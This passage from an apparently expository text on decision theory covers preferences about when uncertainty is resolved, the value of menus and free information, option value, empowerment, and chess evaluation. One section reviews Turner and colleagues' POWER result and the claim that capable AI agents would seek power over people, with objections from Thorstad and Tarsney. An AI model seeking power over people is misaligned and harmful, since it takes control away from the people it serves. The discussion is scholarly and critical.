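Economists first studied this problem with income and spending instead of postings and languages. Mossin (1969) raised it in *A note on uncertainty and preferences in a temporal context*. Spence and Zeckhauser (1972), in *The Effect of the Timing of Consumption Decisions*, considered how someone's choice of lottery depends on whether she decides what to consume before or after the draw. David Kreps and Evan Porteus returned to the subject in 1979, and Machina (1984), in *Temporal risk and the nature of induced preferences*, allowed for a somewhat wider class of preferences. Preferences over income are called "induced" because they come from preferences over what the income will buy.

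Suppose a worker earns 100 this year and has an even chance of a promotion, which would raise next year's income from 100 to 300. She can save and borrow without interest, and spending c in a year has a utility of √c. If she hears about the promotion now, she spends 200 a year with it and 100 a year without it. Her total utility over the two years is then 28.28 or 20, which averages 24.14. If she hears next year, she must decide this year's spending without knowing. Her best choice is to spend about 127, between the 100 and 200 she would spend if she knew, and her average total utility falls to 23.80.

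An expected utility function over total income would assign the even chance a value of 24.14 in both cases. The gap is smaller than the diplomat's because a compromise on spending does fairly well either way, whereas learning half of each language would be of little use to him.

If the worker could neither save nor borrow, she would spend 100 this year whatever she heard. Her prospects would then be worth 23.66 whether the news came early or late, and hearing early would have no practical use.

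### Wanting early news as such

She might still want to know. Chew and Epstein (1989), in *The Structure of Preferences and Attitudes towards the Timing of the Resolution*, imagine a doctoral student about to leave for a month in France. The holiday is already paid for and he will go in any case. His examiners have graded his exams, and he can hear the result before he leaves or when he returns. Some students would want to know before leaving, some would rather wait, and others wouldn't care. Chew and Epstein regard all these attitudes as rational.

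*Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory* (Kreps and Porteus, 1978) gave axioms for preferences about when uncertainty is resolved, and showed that no single utility function over the payoffs can represent them. In a two-period version of the model, the person first calculates the ordinary expected utility z of what lies ahead, given what he knows at the end of the first period. He then applies an increasing function φ to z and averages φ(z) over what he might learn in that period.

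Suppose the student has an even chance of passing, and that a pass is worth 1 and a fail is worth 0. During the holiday, z will be either 1 or 0 if he hears early, and 0.5 if he hears late. With φ(z) = z², early news is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 and late news is worth 0.5² = 0.25, so he wants to know before he goes. With φ(z) = √z, early news is still worth 0.5 but late news is worth √0.5 ≈ 0.71, so he would rather wait. In general, a person prefers early news if φ is convex and late news if φ is concave, and is indifferent to timing if φ is linear.

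The student makes no language or spending decision that could be added to his outcomes. An ordinary utility function can represent his preference only if the outcomes include when he learned the result, so that "passed, and knew it in France" differs from "passed, and found out at home".

Chew and Epstein change the example to show when timing should matter less. The student has now finished his degree and is waiting to hear from two universities that he likes equally. One has made him an offer, but he doesn't yet know which. Chew and Epstein expect more people to be indifferent to the timing here, because neither answer would be better news than the other. In Kreps and Porteus's model he must be indifferent, since z is the same whichever university made the offer.

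Yet the diplomat likes his two postings equally, and early news doubles the value of his prospects. So Kreps and Porteus's 1978 model, applied to postings alone, can't represent his preferences. It allows early news to be better than late news, but it still requires independence among risks that all resolve at the same later date, and the diplomat violates independence there too.

Chew and Epstein also prove a theorem that shows which assumption the diplomat gives up. Suppose a person's preferences are continuous, she never later regrets an earlier choice, and she doesn't care when uncertainty is resolved. Then her preferences over later risks must follow expected utility, and with more than two periods, so must her preferences throughout. The diplomat's plans are consistent, since hearing some of the news never makes him regret a plan that allowed for it. But he does care when uncertainty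 is resolved, so the theorem doesn't apply to his preferences over postings.

### Actions nobody sees

The line between practical and intrinsic reasons depends on which actions an observer knows about. Ergin and Sarver (2015), in *Hidden actions and preferences for timing of resolution of uncertainty*, return to the worker who cannot save or borrow. She may still want to know about her promotion so that she can buy durable goods that suit her later income, or prepare herself mentally. Both are practical uses for the news, but an economist who recorded only her income and spending would think she wanted early news for its own sake.

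Ergin and Sarver prove that a preference for early news can always be represented in this way under fairly general conditions. In their model, a person first learns which menu A she will have, then takes an action θ that the observer doesn't see, and finally chooses from the menu. The menu's value is

V(A) = max over θ of [E(max over p in A of U(p,ω;θ)) − c(θ)]

- p is an option on the menu, which may itself be a lottery.
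- ω stands for her tastes at the time she chooses from the menu, which she may not know when she takes the hidden action.
- U(p,ω;θ) is the utility of the option given those tastes and the hidden action.
- c(θ) is the cost of the hidden action, and E averages over ω.

A lottery over menus is worth the average of the menus' values, weighted by probability. Her preferences have this form exactly when they meet three conditions. First, her ranking of such lotteries is complete, transitive and continuous, satisfies independence for the uncertainty resolved first, and obeys a technical limit on how sharply values can change. Second, she never prefers late news to early news. Third, she never prefers a menu to a larger one that contains it.

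The proof runs the earlier argument about convexity in reverse. A preference for early news makes V convex, and a convex function is the highest of the straight lines that lie below it. Each line can then stand for an action. The student with φ(z) = z² shows how this works, because

z² = max over θ of (2θz − θ²)

He behaves as if he chose how far to count on passing, at a level θ between 0 and 1. Counting on it lowers his utility by θ² and adds 2θ if he passes. If he knows he has passed, he chooses θ = 1 and gets 1. If he knows he has failed, he chooses 0 and gets 0. With an even chance of each, he chooses 0.5 and gets 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. These are the same values as before, so his taste for early news can be explained as a wish to prepare for the result.

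Ergin and Sarver place Machina's 1984 model within the same scheme. In his model, the person knows what her tastes will be after each hidden action, but the action can change how she ranks the options. The diplomat fits this model because her choice of language determines which posting is better. In the version that matches Kreps and Porteus, the hidden action can change how much is at stake but not how she ranks the options.

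The theorem doesn't show that anyone really takes such an action. Different sets of actions, tastes and probabilities can produce the same choices, so we can't tell from the choices whether the student is preparing himself or simply dislikes waiting. A preference for late news needs a different formula because its function is concave. A concave function is the lowest of the lines above it rather than the highest of the lines below it, so it can't come from someone choosing the best action for herself.

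The cause still matters for anyone deciding when to release information. In an example from Ergin and Sarver, two students apply to two schools, a and b. The first student has priority at a and the second at b. If the second asks for b, the first goes to a, whatever she requests. If the second asks for a, the first gets whichever school she ranks higher. The first student may want to know the second's request before making her own.

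One reason could be that she needs to find a house near her school. In that case, running the same procedure earlier in the year would help her. Another could be that comparing the schools takes effort. Suppose the better school for her is worth 1 and the other 0, each school is equally likely to be the better one, and the effort of finding out which lowers her utility by 0.2. If there is only a 0.3 chance that her ranking will matter, comparing them in advance adds 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, which is less than the 0.2 she loses, so she ranks them blindly and expects 0.5. If she first learned whether she had a choice, she would compare them only when it mattered, and expect 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.59. Running the whole procedure earlier wouldn't help her, because she would still have to rank the schools before learning whether her ranking mattered.

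### The price of knowing early

Experiments that pay people in money can't easily separate the two reasons, because someone who knows what she will be paid can change her spending now. Meissner and Pfeiffer (2017), in *Measuring Preferences Over the Temporal Resolution of Consumption Uncertainty*, therefore let people choose between amounts of tedious work and free time. Their 61 participants, mostly undergraduates in Berlin, came to a laboratory for an initial session, a second a week later, and a third four weeks after that. The last two sessions each lasted 90 minutes, divided into 180 half-minute units. Participants spent each unit either working, which meant moving four sliders on a screen to a given value, or watching YouTube.

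A coin toss decided whether the final session would contain 10 units of work or 170. Participants chose between having the toss at the end of the first session and having it at the start of the last, five weeks later. The middle session contained 100 units of YouTube if they chose the early toss, and between 30 and 170 units, depending on the question, if they chose the late one. The computer presented 14 such choices in random order among 42 others about risk and time, and one of the 56 was carried out.

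Someone who took the early toss when the late one offered 110 units of YouTube, but switched when it offered 120, would be roughly indifferent at 115, so she would be giving up 15 units to know early. Expected viewing with the early toss was 100 units in the middle session and 90 in the last, so her premium would be 15/190, or 7.9%.

On average, participants gave up 4.52% of their expected viewing to know early, but the median was zero. This premium was below 2% for 59% of them, between 2% and 10% for 26%, and above 10% for 15%. Two people always chose the early toss, even when it meant giving up more than a third of their viewing. Nobody had a strong preference for late news. Meissner and Pfeiffer let participants use only YouTube, not the whole internet, so that they couldn't spend the time on tasks they would otherwise do elsewhere. Meissner and Pfeiffer grant that knowing one's workload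 may still have had some practical use, in which case the figures overstate the pure taste for early news.

They also tested recursive utility, a family of models that the economists Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin built on Kreps and Porteus's work. Its usual form is

Uₜ = [Cₜ^ρ + β(E[Uₜ₊₁^α])^(ρ/α)]^(1/ρ)

Here C is consumption and β is a discount factor. Lower values of α mean a stronger dislike of risk, and lower values of ρ mean a stronger dislike of uneven consumption over time. The formula implies a preference for early news if α is below ρ and for late news if α is above ρ. If α and ρ are equal, the formula reduces to expected utility and the timing of news doesn't matter.

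Meissner and Pfeiffer estimated α and ρ from the other 42 choices and used them to predict each person's premium. For the group, both estimates were 0.708, which implies indifference. For individuals, the predictions had no significant relation to the premiums people accepted. The published version, *Measuring preferences over the temporal resolution of consumption uncertainty* (2022), gives an average premium of around 5% and reports that the correlation was negative. So some people do seem to want early news, but the formula doesn't predict which people.

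### What indifference to timing costs a theory

Financial economists use recursive utility because it lets them set α and ρ separately, which helps explain asset prices. *Time consistency, temporal resolution indifference, and the separation of time and risk* (Kubler, Selden and Wei, 2026) discusses a drawback of this separation, citing Epstein, Farhi and Strzalecki's calculation that one leading model implies people would give up about 30% of their lifetime consumption to resolve all risk now, even though they couldn't act on the information. A five-week experiment with sliders can't establish how much people would give up to learn about a lifetime, but a median of zero makes the 30% figure harder to believe. Kubler and colleagues report that roughly 40% of Meissner and Pfeiffer's participants were indifferent to when risk was resolved.

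It is hard to drop the taste for early news from a model, however. Kubler and colleagues list three properties that economists want: consistency over time, separate attitudes to risk and time, and room for indifference to when uncertainty is resolved. Standard models generally can't have all three. Chew and Epstein's theorem suggests why: consistency and indifference to timing together lead back to expected utility, where the same curvature governs attitudes to both risk and time.

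Kubler and colleagues examine a model that gives up consistency instead. It replaces the uncertain consumption of each future year with the certain amount the person likes equally well and adds up the discounted utilities of those amounts. In this model, the person doesn't care when uncertainty is resolved, but she may want to abandon her plan once some of it is. Like Ulysses, she then has to choose between naive, sophisticated and resolute planning.

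They find that this conflict can disappear for someone deciding how much to save and how to invest it. With the usual forms of utility, her plans are consistent exactly when the certainty equivalent of her portfolio's return in each period is the same whatever has happened before. Independent and identically distributed returns meet this condition. What she learns then gives her no reason to change her mix of investments or revise her plan. The model also implies exactly the same saving and investment as recursive utility, although only recursive utility implies that she would pay for early news. In this case, therefore, we can't tell from her saving and investment whether she has a taste for early news.

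When the condition fails, the welfare loss from inconsistency depends on how readily people shift consumption between years, measured by the elasticity of intertemporal substitution. In simulations with a relative risk aversion of 10, resolute and sophisticated planning differed by about 1% of welfare when this elasticity was between 0.5 and 0.75, and by about 4% when it was 1.5. Kubler and colleagues caution that these losses aren't directly comparable with the 30% premium, because the two calculations assume different patterns of risk.

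Other market data suggest that investors prefer early news. *Identifying Preference for Early Resolution from Asset Prices* tests for this preference using the extra return investors demand over the period when they find out how informative a coming economic announcement will be. The prices of options on the S&P 500 share index before US Federal Reserve interest-rate announcements support such a preference. But by Ergin and Sarver's argument, an investor who appears to want early news for its own sake may have a use for it that the prices don't show.

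## Valuing options before their use is known

The diplomat and the worker knew what they wanted and were waiting for news about the world. Sometimes, though, an agent has to secure her options before she knows which she will want, so she can't value a menu by the item that looks best today.

### A menu for an unknown appetite

Someone is booking a restaurant for a dinner several months away. One restaurant serves only fish, another only vegetables, and a third both. On the night, she is equally likely to want fish or vegetables. The dish she wants will be worth 1 and the other 0.

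| Menu | In the mood for fish | In the mood for vegetables | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Vegetables | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each dish is worth 0.5 to her today, but the longer menu is worth 1 because she will order after she knows her mood. To value the menu, she should find the best dish for each mood and then average their values. If she gave the menu the value of its best dish today, she would get 0.5 and see no reason to prefer the third restaurant.

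Koopmans (1962), in *On Flexibility of Future Preference*, took up choices of this kind, and Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, gave them an exact form. Kreps starts from a person's ranking of menus and assumes nothing about her later tastes. The ranking has to meet three conditions:

- It is complete and transitive.
- A menu is at least as good as any smaller menu it contains.
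- If adding certain items to a menu brings no improvement, adding them to a larger menu that contains it brings none either.

The third condition makes sense for someone who will pick only one item. If vegetables add nothing to a menu of fish, they add nothing to a menu of fish and soup, because soup can't make vegetables more useful to her.

When the number of items is finite, a ranking meets these conditions exactly when some function of the following form represents it:

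V(x) = Σ max over b in x of U(b,s)

Here x is a menu, b is an item on it, and the sum runs over s, the tastes she may turn out to have. In the restaurant example, U(b,s) is the dish's value in a given mood times 0.5, the probability of that mood. Her ranking of menus depends only on these products. A mood with probability 0.5 in which fish is worth 1 contributes as much as a mood with probability 0.25 in which fish is worth 2, so we can't infer from the ranking how likely she thinks each mood is.

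Someone who knew her future taste would never prefer a combined menu to both of the menus it combines, since her favorite item would already be on one of them. The diner does prefer the combined menu, and Kreps treats this as the sign that she is uncertain about what she will want.

### Which tastes, and when fewer options are better

A ranking of menus may fit several quite different sets of future tastes. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, give the example of a person who always prefers the longer menu. With three dishes, either of these accounts explains her ranking:

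| Dish | Utility in three possible moods, first account | Utility in three possible moods, second account |
|---|---|---|
| Fish | 2, 1, 1 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Vegetables | 1, 2, 1 | 0, 2, 1 |
| Rice | 1, 1, 2 | 1, 0, 2 |

On the first account, she will have one favourite and be indifferent between the other two dishes. Menus of one, two and three dishes are worth 4, 5 and 6. On the second account, she will never be indifferent between dishes, and the menus are worth 3, 5 and 6. Longer menus are worth more on both accounts, so no choice between menus of dishes can distinguish the two accounts.

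Dekel and colleagues solve this by allowing lotteries on the menu. If a menu offers fish or a coin toss between vegetables and rice, then on the first account it is worth 5 with or without an added coin toss between fish and vegetables. On the second account, the addition raises the menu's value from 4.5 to 5, because in the second mood it gives her 1.5 where the other options give her only 1. Whether she values the extra lottery therefore shows which account is right. Dekel and colleagues prove that if her later tastes follow expected utility theory, essentially only one set of tastes fits her ranking. Apart from consistency and continuity, they require only that she not care about being able to randomise among the items on a menu. The result still doesn't reveal the probabilities of the tastes.

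They also drop Kreps's second condition, because a person may have reasons to prefer fewer options. She may want to commit herself for strategic reasons, find long menus tiring to think about, or fear temptation. Some tastes can then enter the sum with a minus sign. For the dieter choosing between cafés, let salad be worth 10 and cake 9 when she orders, and let the strength of her craving be 0 for salad and 3 for cake. A menu is worth its best order minus the strongest craving it provokes:

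- salad only: 10 − 0 = 10
- salad and cake: 10 − 3 = 7

She orders salad in both cafés and would give up 3 to avoid the one with cake. If she also had a separate craving of 3 for crisps, a menu with all three foods would be worth 4, while a menu with salad and only one of the temptations would be worth 7. Gul and Pesendorfer's model can't produce this last pattern, because it requires a menu that combines two others to rank between them.

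### Free information

The diner gains by learning her mood before she orders, and people gain in the same way from learning about the world. Suppose the woman can take a free aptitude test, before choosing between the job and the course, that shows for certain whether she would pass the exam. With the original figures, the job has a total value of 20 and the course is worth 24 if she passes and 14 if she fails. She takes the course after a good result and the job after a bad one, so her prospects are worth 0.8 × 24 + 0.2 × 20 = 23.2. Without the test they are worth 22. The test adds 1.2 because it gives her a 0.2 chance of avoiding a mistake that would leave her 6 worse off.

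In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers expected utility. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds the idea earlier in an unpublished note by the philosopher Frank Ramsey and in a 1931 article by Hosiasson. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, sets out the proof compactly. Let P(Eₖ) be the probability that the agent will learn Eₖ, and let EU(Aⱼ|Eₖ) be the expected utility of act Aⱼ given Eₖ. Her prospects are then worth:

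- if she chooses now: max over j of Σₖ P(Eₖ) EU(Aⱼ|Eₖ)
- if she learns first: Σₖ P(Eₖ) max over j of EU(Aⱼ|Eₖ)

As with the diplomat's languages, the same act has to serve for every answer if she acts before learning, but she can choose the best act for each answer if she learns first. So learning first can't be worse, and it is better unless some single act is best whatever she learns.

The proof depends on several assumptions:

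- The information costs nothing, including time and missed opportunities.
- Looking for it does not change the value of any act or the facts on which the acts depend.
- The agent expects to revise her probabilities by conditionalisation, which means adopting the probabilities she now has given what she learns, and then to maximise expected utility.
- The possible answers exclude one another, and she will learn exactly which one is true.

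Each of the theorem's assumptions can fail. Someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography would rather not learn who the murderer is, because knowing would spoil the novel. One of Schwarz's readers replies that reading a spoiled novel is a different act, but then learning the answer has changed which options are available, and the theorem doesn't cover that case either.

The agent with the urn of orange and white balls breaks the third assumption, because she doesn't maximise expected utility. When the orange prize is $1 million, she would pay a little to choose before learning the colour of the ball, because she foresees that if she learned it was white, she would give up the certain million for the gamble. Bradley and Steele show in *Can free evidence be bad?* that, under plausible rules for choosing, Good's theorem also fails for agents whose beliefs are too imprecise to give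 exact probabilities.

In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow challenge the last assumption with the example of an unmarked clock. Its single hand points in one of 60 directions, and someone who glances at it can tell the direction only to within one position either way. He can buy a bet that costs 60 cents and pays $1 if the position is odd, or a similar bet on even. If he doesn't look, he should buy neither. If he looks when the hand is at 52, he learns only that it is at 51, 52 or 53. Two of those positions are odd, so he buys the odd bet and loses. The same thing happens at every position, so he should refuse to look.

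The example assumes he can't work out what he has learned. If he knew that his evidence was exactly "51, 52 or 53", he could infer that the hand was at 52. It also assumes he treats the three positions as equally likely. If he gave the middle one a probability of 0.8, looking would help him. Ahmed and Salow reply to the first point that it is far from obvious how inexact perception works, and that a supposed platitude shouldn't depend on it. This seems a fair criticism of calling Good's theorem a platitude, but it gives the woman no reason to refuse an aptitude test whose result she can read.

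In a case from Schwarz, a psychologist has put $1 into whichever of two boxes she thinks a man would take if he had no evidence favouring either. Someone offers him a note that names one box as holding the money and is 90% likely to be right. If he leaves the note unread, he expects to get the dollar whichever box he takes, because she will have predicted his choice. If he reads it, he will follow it and expects only 90 cents. According to causal decision theory, which ranks acts by what they bring about, he should not read the note. His choice without the note would be evidence of where the money is, and he loses that evidence by reading the note.

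### Waiting to develop land

An owner can develop a valley now or leave it alone and decide next year. Development is worth 12 whenever it happens, and nobody can undo it. Preserving the valley will prove to be worth either 20 or 0, with equal probability. The owner's choices are worth:

- developing now: 12
- waiting, but learning nothing: the larger of 12 and 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0 = 10, which is 12
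- waiting and learning what preservation is worth: 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 12 = 16

The prospect of learning adds 4 to the value of waiting. Economists call this quantity option value or quasi-option value. Arrow and Fisher (1974) introduced it in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, as did Henry (1974) in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*. Fisher's *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) defines it as the average value of making the best choice after learning, minus the value of the choice that is best on average. The diner's third restaurant has the same advantage over the other two. The owner benefits from option value even without being averse to risk.

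Irreversibility matters because it means that developing the valley now leaves the owner fewer choices next year than waiting does. If the owner could restore the valley at no cost, developing now would also leave both choices open next year, and waiting would have no advantage.

Now suppose that developing now brings in rent of r this year. The owner should wait if r is less than 4. Someone who replaced the uncertain later benefits with their averages would develop the valley for any rent, however small. Fisher observes that this shortcut may seem irrational but that "generations of benefit/cost analysts, including the present author" have taken it.

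The size of an option value depends on what the analyst compares. Let r be 1. If the owner waits, learning still adds 4. But without the chance to learn, the owner would have developed the valley at once, which is worth 13. Waiting and learning is worth 16, so overall the chance to learn adds only 16 − 13 = 3. Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) distinguishes these two quantities, and *Quasi-option value*, an OECD chapter on cost-benefit analysis, uses the second. If the alternative were to preserve the valley for ever, which is worth 10, waiting and learning would add 6.

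Fisher also shows that the same formula gives the value of a firm's option to postpone an investment, as the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck calculate it. Dixit and Pindyck stress the firm's flexibility, whereas Arrow and Fisher stress information. Here each is valuable only with the other, because information about the valley is useless to an owner who has already built on it, and an owner who will never learn more has no reason to wait.

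It isn't always clear which choice keeps more options open. The OECD chapter notes that delaying cuts in greenhouse gases avoids unrecoverable spending but allows warming that may be irreversible. Estimates of how large option values are in practice also differ. The chapter reports a survey of 158 people about water quality in Clear Lake, Iowa, which implied that losing a year's chance to learn more reduced what respondents would pay for improvements by over 75%. That figure comes from a small sample and hypothetical payments, so it reflects people's reluctance to commit themselves more than the benefits of waiting. A study of Costa Rican forests also found that option value justified more conservation, but that it mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth.

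### Counting what an agent can reach

Most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even if they have no wine to open. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, use this example to suggest that people judge how prepared they are without considering every life they might lead. To value their options, the diner needed a list of moods and the landowner needed a list of payoffs. Someone without either list might still measure how much she can do.

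Empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed in 2005, is a measure of this kind:

empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A;S′)

A is the agent's action or sequence of actions, S′ is what it observes afterwards, and p(a) assigns a probability to each action. I(A;S′) is the mutual information between A and S′, or how much learning one reduces uncertainty about the other on average. Engineers use the same quantity for the capacity of a communication channel. If each action has one definite result, empowerment in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of results the agent can bring about and tell apart.

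An agent on a grid can stay put or move one square in any of four directions. In the middle of an open floor it can reach five squares, so its one-step empowerment is log₂5 = 2.32 bits. In a corner it can reach three, which gives 1.58 bits, and in a closed cell only one, which gives 0. It has the same five actions in all three places. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) makes the same point with an agent that has 100 actions, 99 of which do the same thing. Its empowerment is 1 bit, the same as if it had only two actions. Random effects don't count either. If each of two buttons turns on a lamp half the time, choosing between them gives the agent no empowerment over the lamp.

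Empowerment doesn't measure whether any of the results matter. Salge and colleagues acknowledge that an agent maximising it won't seek a goal that lies in a place with few options, such as a dead end. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives a worse case. A robot can give a person control of seven switches that have no bearing on anything she wants, or it can help her reach any one of four goals. She has three steps. With the switches, she can flip one or none at each step, so there are 8³ = 512 possible sequences of events and her empowerment is 9 bits. With the robot's help, she can reach one of the four goals at one of the three steps, or none, which makes 13 sequences and 3.7 bits, so a robot maximising her empowerment would give her the switches.

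One response is to measure only some of the results. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses a "sensor" that picks out the parts of the future an agent seeks to control. Such a sensor would exclude the switches, but someone has to decide what to exclude.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare empowerment with a measure by Heitzig and Potham that uses a list of candidate goals without asking which one the person has. If C(g) is the probability that she would reach goal g if she pursued it, her power is

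log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which makes reliable success count for more. With ζ = 2, one goal she is certain to reach contributes 1 to the sum, while two goals she would each reach half the time contribute 0.5 together. The robot's help gives her a score of log₂4 = 2, and the switches give her the lowest possible score. In 1,000 randomly generated environments, the average rank correlation between empowerment and a score that rises with this power was only 0.58. Every result in these environments was a possible goal, so useless switches can't explain the disagreement.

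### POWER and its price

Turner and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, go back to averaging over possible aims. Their measure, POWER, is the average value an agent could obtain from a situation s if its reward function R came at random from some distribution:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) E[V_R(s) − R(s)]

V_R(s) is the value of s when the agent makes the best choices for R, and E averages over the possible reward functions. The formula subtracts the reward for already being in s because later choices can't affect it. The fraction in front puts the result on the scale of a single step's reward.

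Suppose the agent will move once, to one of n situations, and stay there forever. If each situation's reward is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, independently of the others, POWER is n/(n + 1), which is 1/2 for one reachable situation, 2/3 for two and 3/4 for three. This has the same form as Kreps's sum, with random reward functions in place of moods. But Kreps infers the tastes from the person's ranking of menus, whereas here the theorist chooses the distribution of reward functions.

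How the theorist divides the world into situations can greatly affect POWER. If the only situation within reach is a room with a lamp, counting "lamp on" and "lamp off" as separate situations with independent rewards raises POWER from 1/2 to 2/3. The measure also does not account for what the agent already knows about her aims. If the skilled post is worth only 6 to the woman, passing the exam adds nothing to her prospects. Yet with rewards drawn as above, POWER would still be 2/3 if she passes, when two posts are open to her, and 1/2 if she fails. POWER also assumes that she will know her aims in time and act on them perfectly.

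Turner and colleagues use POWER to argue that for most reward functions the best policy tends to keep options open. Some writers on AI infer that capable artificial agents would seek power over people. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that something can be useful for many aims without being worth what an agent must give up to get it. Money would help Thorstad with many projects, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. On this view, options can have continuation value, but an agent has to weigh that value against everything else in its utility function, and a theorem about random reward functions doesn't determine the result for a particular agent.

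*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) proves that no notion of power that is useful across a wide range of aims can rank all of an agent's options. The restaurants show why this is plausible. For someone who can ignore the extra dish, a restaurant that serves fish and vegetables is at least as good as one that serves only fish, whatever her mood. But whether it is better than one that serves soup and rice depends on which moods are likely and how much each dish would please her.

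### Freedom nobody uses

So far we have valued an option only for what the agent might get by taking it. The economist Amartya Sen argued that freedom of choice can also matter for its own sake. He compares someone who is fasting with someone who is starving. Both eat nothing, but the person fasting could have eaten, and Sen thinks this affects how well each life is going, apart from any chance that she will change her mind.

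In 1990 the economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu asked how to rank menus by the freedom they offer. They proposed three conditions:

- All menus with one item offer the same freedom.
- A menu with two items offers more freedom than a menu with only one of them.
- Adding the same new item to two menus doesn't change how they compare.

They proved that the only ranking that satisfies all three is the one that ranks menus by their number of items. The argument is short for menus of two. Fish alone offers as much freedom as vegetables alone, so fish and rice offer as much as vegetables and rice. Rice alone offers as much as soup alone, so vegetables and rice offer as much as vegetables and soup. Fish and rice therefore offer as much as vegetables and soup, and both offer more than any single dish. The same steps extend the result to longer menus.

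Few people would accept this ranking as it stands. A traveller who can take a train or a red bus seems to have more freedom than one who can take a blue bus or a red bus, but the ranking treats them as equally free because both have two options. This result comes from the third condition, which treats the red bus as the same addition whether the traveller already has a train or a nearly identical bus. Sen himself objected that three terrible options count for as much as three excellent ones. To meet his objection, a measure of freedom has to depend partly on what people want or could reasonably want, which brings it closer to the measures based on possible tastes.

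It is easy to put this kind of value into a utility function if the outcome records the menu as well as the item chosen from it. With the simple count, the utility of choosing b from menu x could be

u(b) + k(|x| − 1)

where |x| is the number of items on the menu and k is the value of each extra one. Let k be 0.1, and take a diner who is certain that she will want fish, worth 1 to her. Fish alone is then worth 1, and fish with vegetables 1.1, so she would give up as much as 0.1 to have vegetables she will never order. Backward induction works as before. A better measure of freedom could replace the count without changing the method.

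It is harder to tell whether someone has such a value. A person who always prefers longer menus fits Kreps's conditions, so an economist who saw only her choices between menus could attribute them to uncertainty about her tastes. Even a diner who says she is certain to want fish would appear unsure if she chose the longer menu. Her later orders are better evidence. If she always expects to order fish and always does, but keeps paying for longer menus, uncertainty about her tastes becomes a poor explanation.

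Sen's claim also covers people who don't care about having options. Such a person has a k of 0, so her own utility function gives no weight to losing them, but Sen could still say that the loss makes her life worse. The value would then belong in the function that a government or a philosopher uses to assess her life, not the one that guides her choices. Even in the assessor's function, any fixed k implies that good enough fish makes up for a shorter menu. An assessor who thinks that nothing could make up for a loss of freedom would have to use an ordered list of numbers instead, as for someone who refuses any risk of breaking a promise.

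## Estimating continuation value when the tree is too large

Every tree so far has been small enough to solve by hand. In principle, chess can be solved the same way. With best play by both sides, each position is a win, a draw or a loss, and a program could find out which by working back from the end of the game, taking the highest value at its own moves and the lowest at its opponent's. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, explained why no machine could do this. A player usually has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possible sequences, and 40 moves by each side give 10¹²⁰. A machine that checked a million sequences a second would take over 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move.

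The proof that folding works shows that a correct function exists, but not that anyone can compute it. Shannon's alternative for chess was to search a few moves ahead, stop, and estimate the value of each position reached. The program then works backwards from these estimates as if they were exact. Occasionally they are, because computers have solved every position with seven or fewer pieces.

### Material and position

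Shannon gave an example of an evaluation function, a formula that estimates a position's value from features of the board. The estimate, f, is a weighted sum. For each feature, the program subtracts Black's count from White's and multiplies the difference by a weight:

| Feature counted | Weight |
|---|---|
| Kings | 200 |
| Queens | 9 |
| Rooks | 5 |
| Bishops and knights | 3 |
| Pawns | 1 |
| Doubled, backward and isolated pawns, which are hard to defend | −0.5 |
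| Legal moves available | 0.1 |

The king's weight is larger than everything else combined, so checkmate outweighs any other gain. Suppose White is a pawn ahead, but one of White's pawns is isolated and Black has eight more legal moves. Then f = 1 − 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, which slightly favours Black. The weight on legal moves rewards having options, much as empowerment does, but Shannon called the size of this weight a rough estimate.

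An exact function would need only three values, for a win, a draw or a loss, but f can take many, and Shannon thought it should. A perfect player wins just as surely with an extra pawn as with an extra queen, but a real player finds it much easier to win with the queen. So a useful estimate depends partly on how well the player will play later. The woman's estimate of what passing is worth similarly depends on whether she might drop the skilled post.

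To look ahead, the program applies f to the positions at the end of its search. In Shannon's illustration, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. Black's best replies leave White with scores of 1, −7 and −6, so White should play the first move.

### Stopping in the middle of an exchange

If White captures Black's queen and Black is about to capture White's, a program that stops between the two captures counts White as 9 points ahead, even though Black's next move removes the whole advantage. Shannon therefore wanted the program to keep searching until the position was quiet, with no piece under serious attack, before applying f. According to *The Historical Development of Computer Chess and its Impact on Artificial Intelligence*, Alan Turing similarly recommended in 1953 evaluating only "dead positions", which have no outstanding captures.

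Following the captures to their end isn't always enough. In the opening trap where Black can take a queen and lose the game, White could capture the bishop that took the queen. Black would then have won a queen for a bishop and a pawn, a gain of 5 points, and the position might look quiet. The program finds the checkmate only if it also follows White's checks. Shannon proposed searching forceful moves such as checks and captures further than others, even when they look bad at first. He cited an experiment by the psychologist Adriaan de Groot in which a chess master considered only 44 positions before choosing a move, some of them several moves deep.

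### Monte Carlo tree search

Another way to estimate a position's value is to play many games from it and average the results. Monte Carlo tree search does this while building a tree of the moves it has tried. Kemmerling, Lütticke and Schmitt (2023), in *Beyond Games*, divide each round into four steps:

1. **Selection.** Starting from the present position, the program follows moves already in the tree until it reaches a position with no successors there.
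2. **Expansion.** It adds one or more of the positions that could come next.
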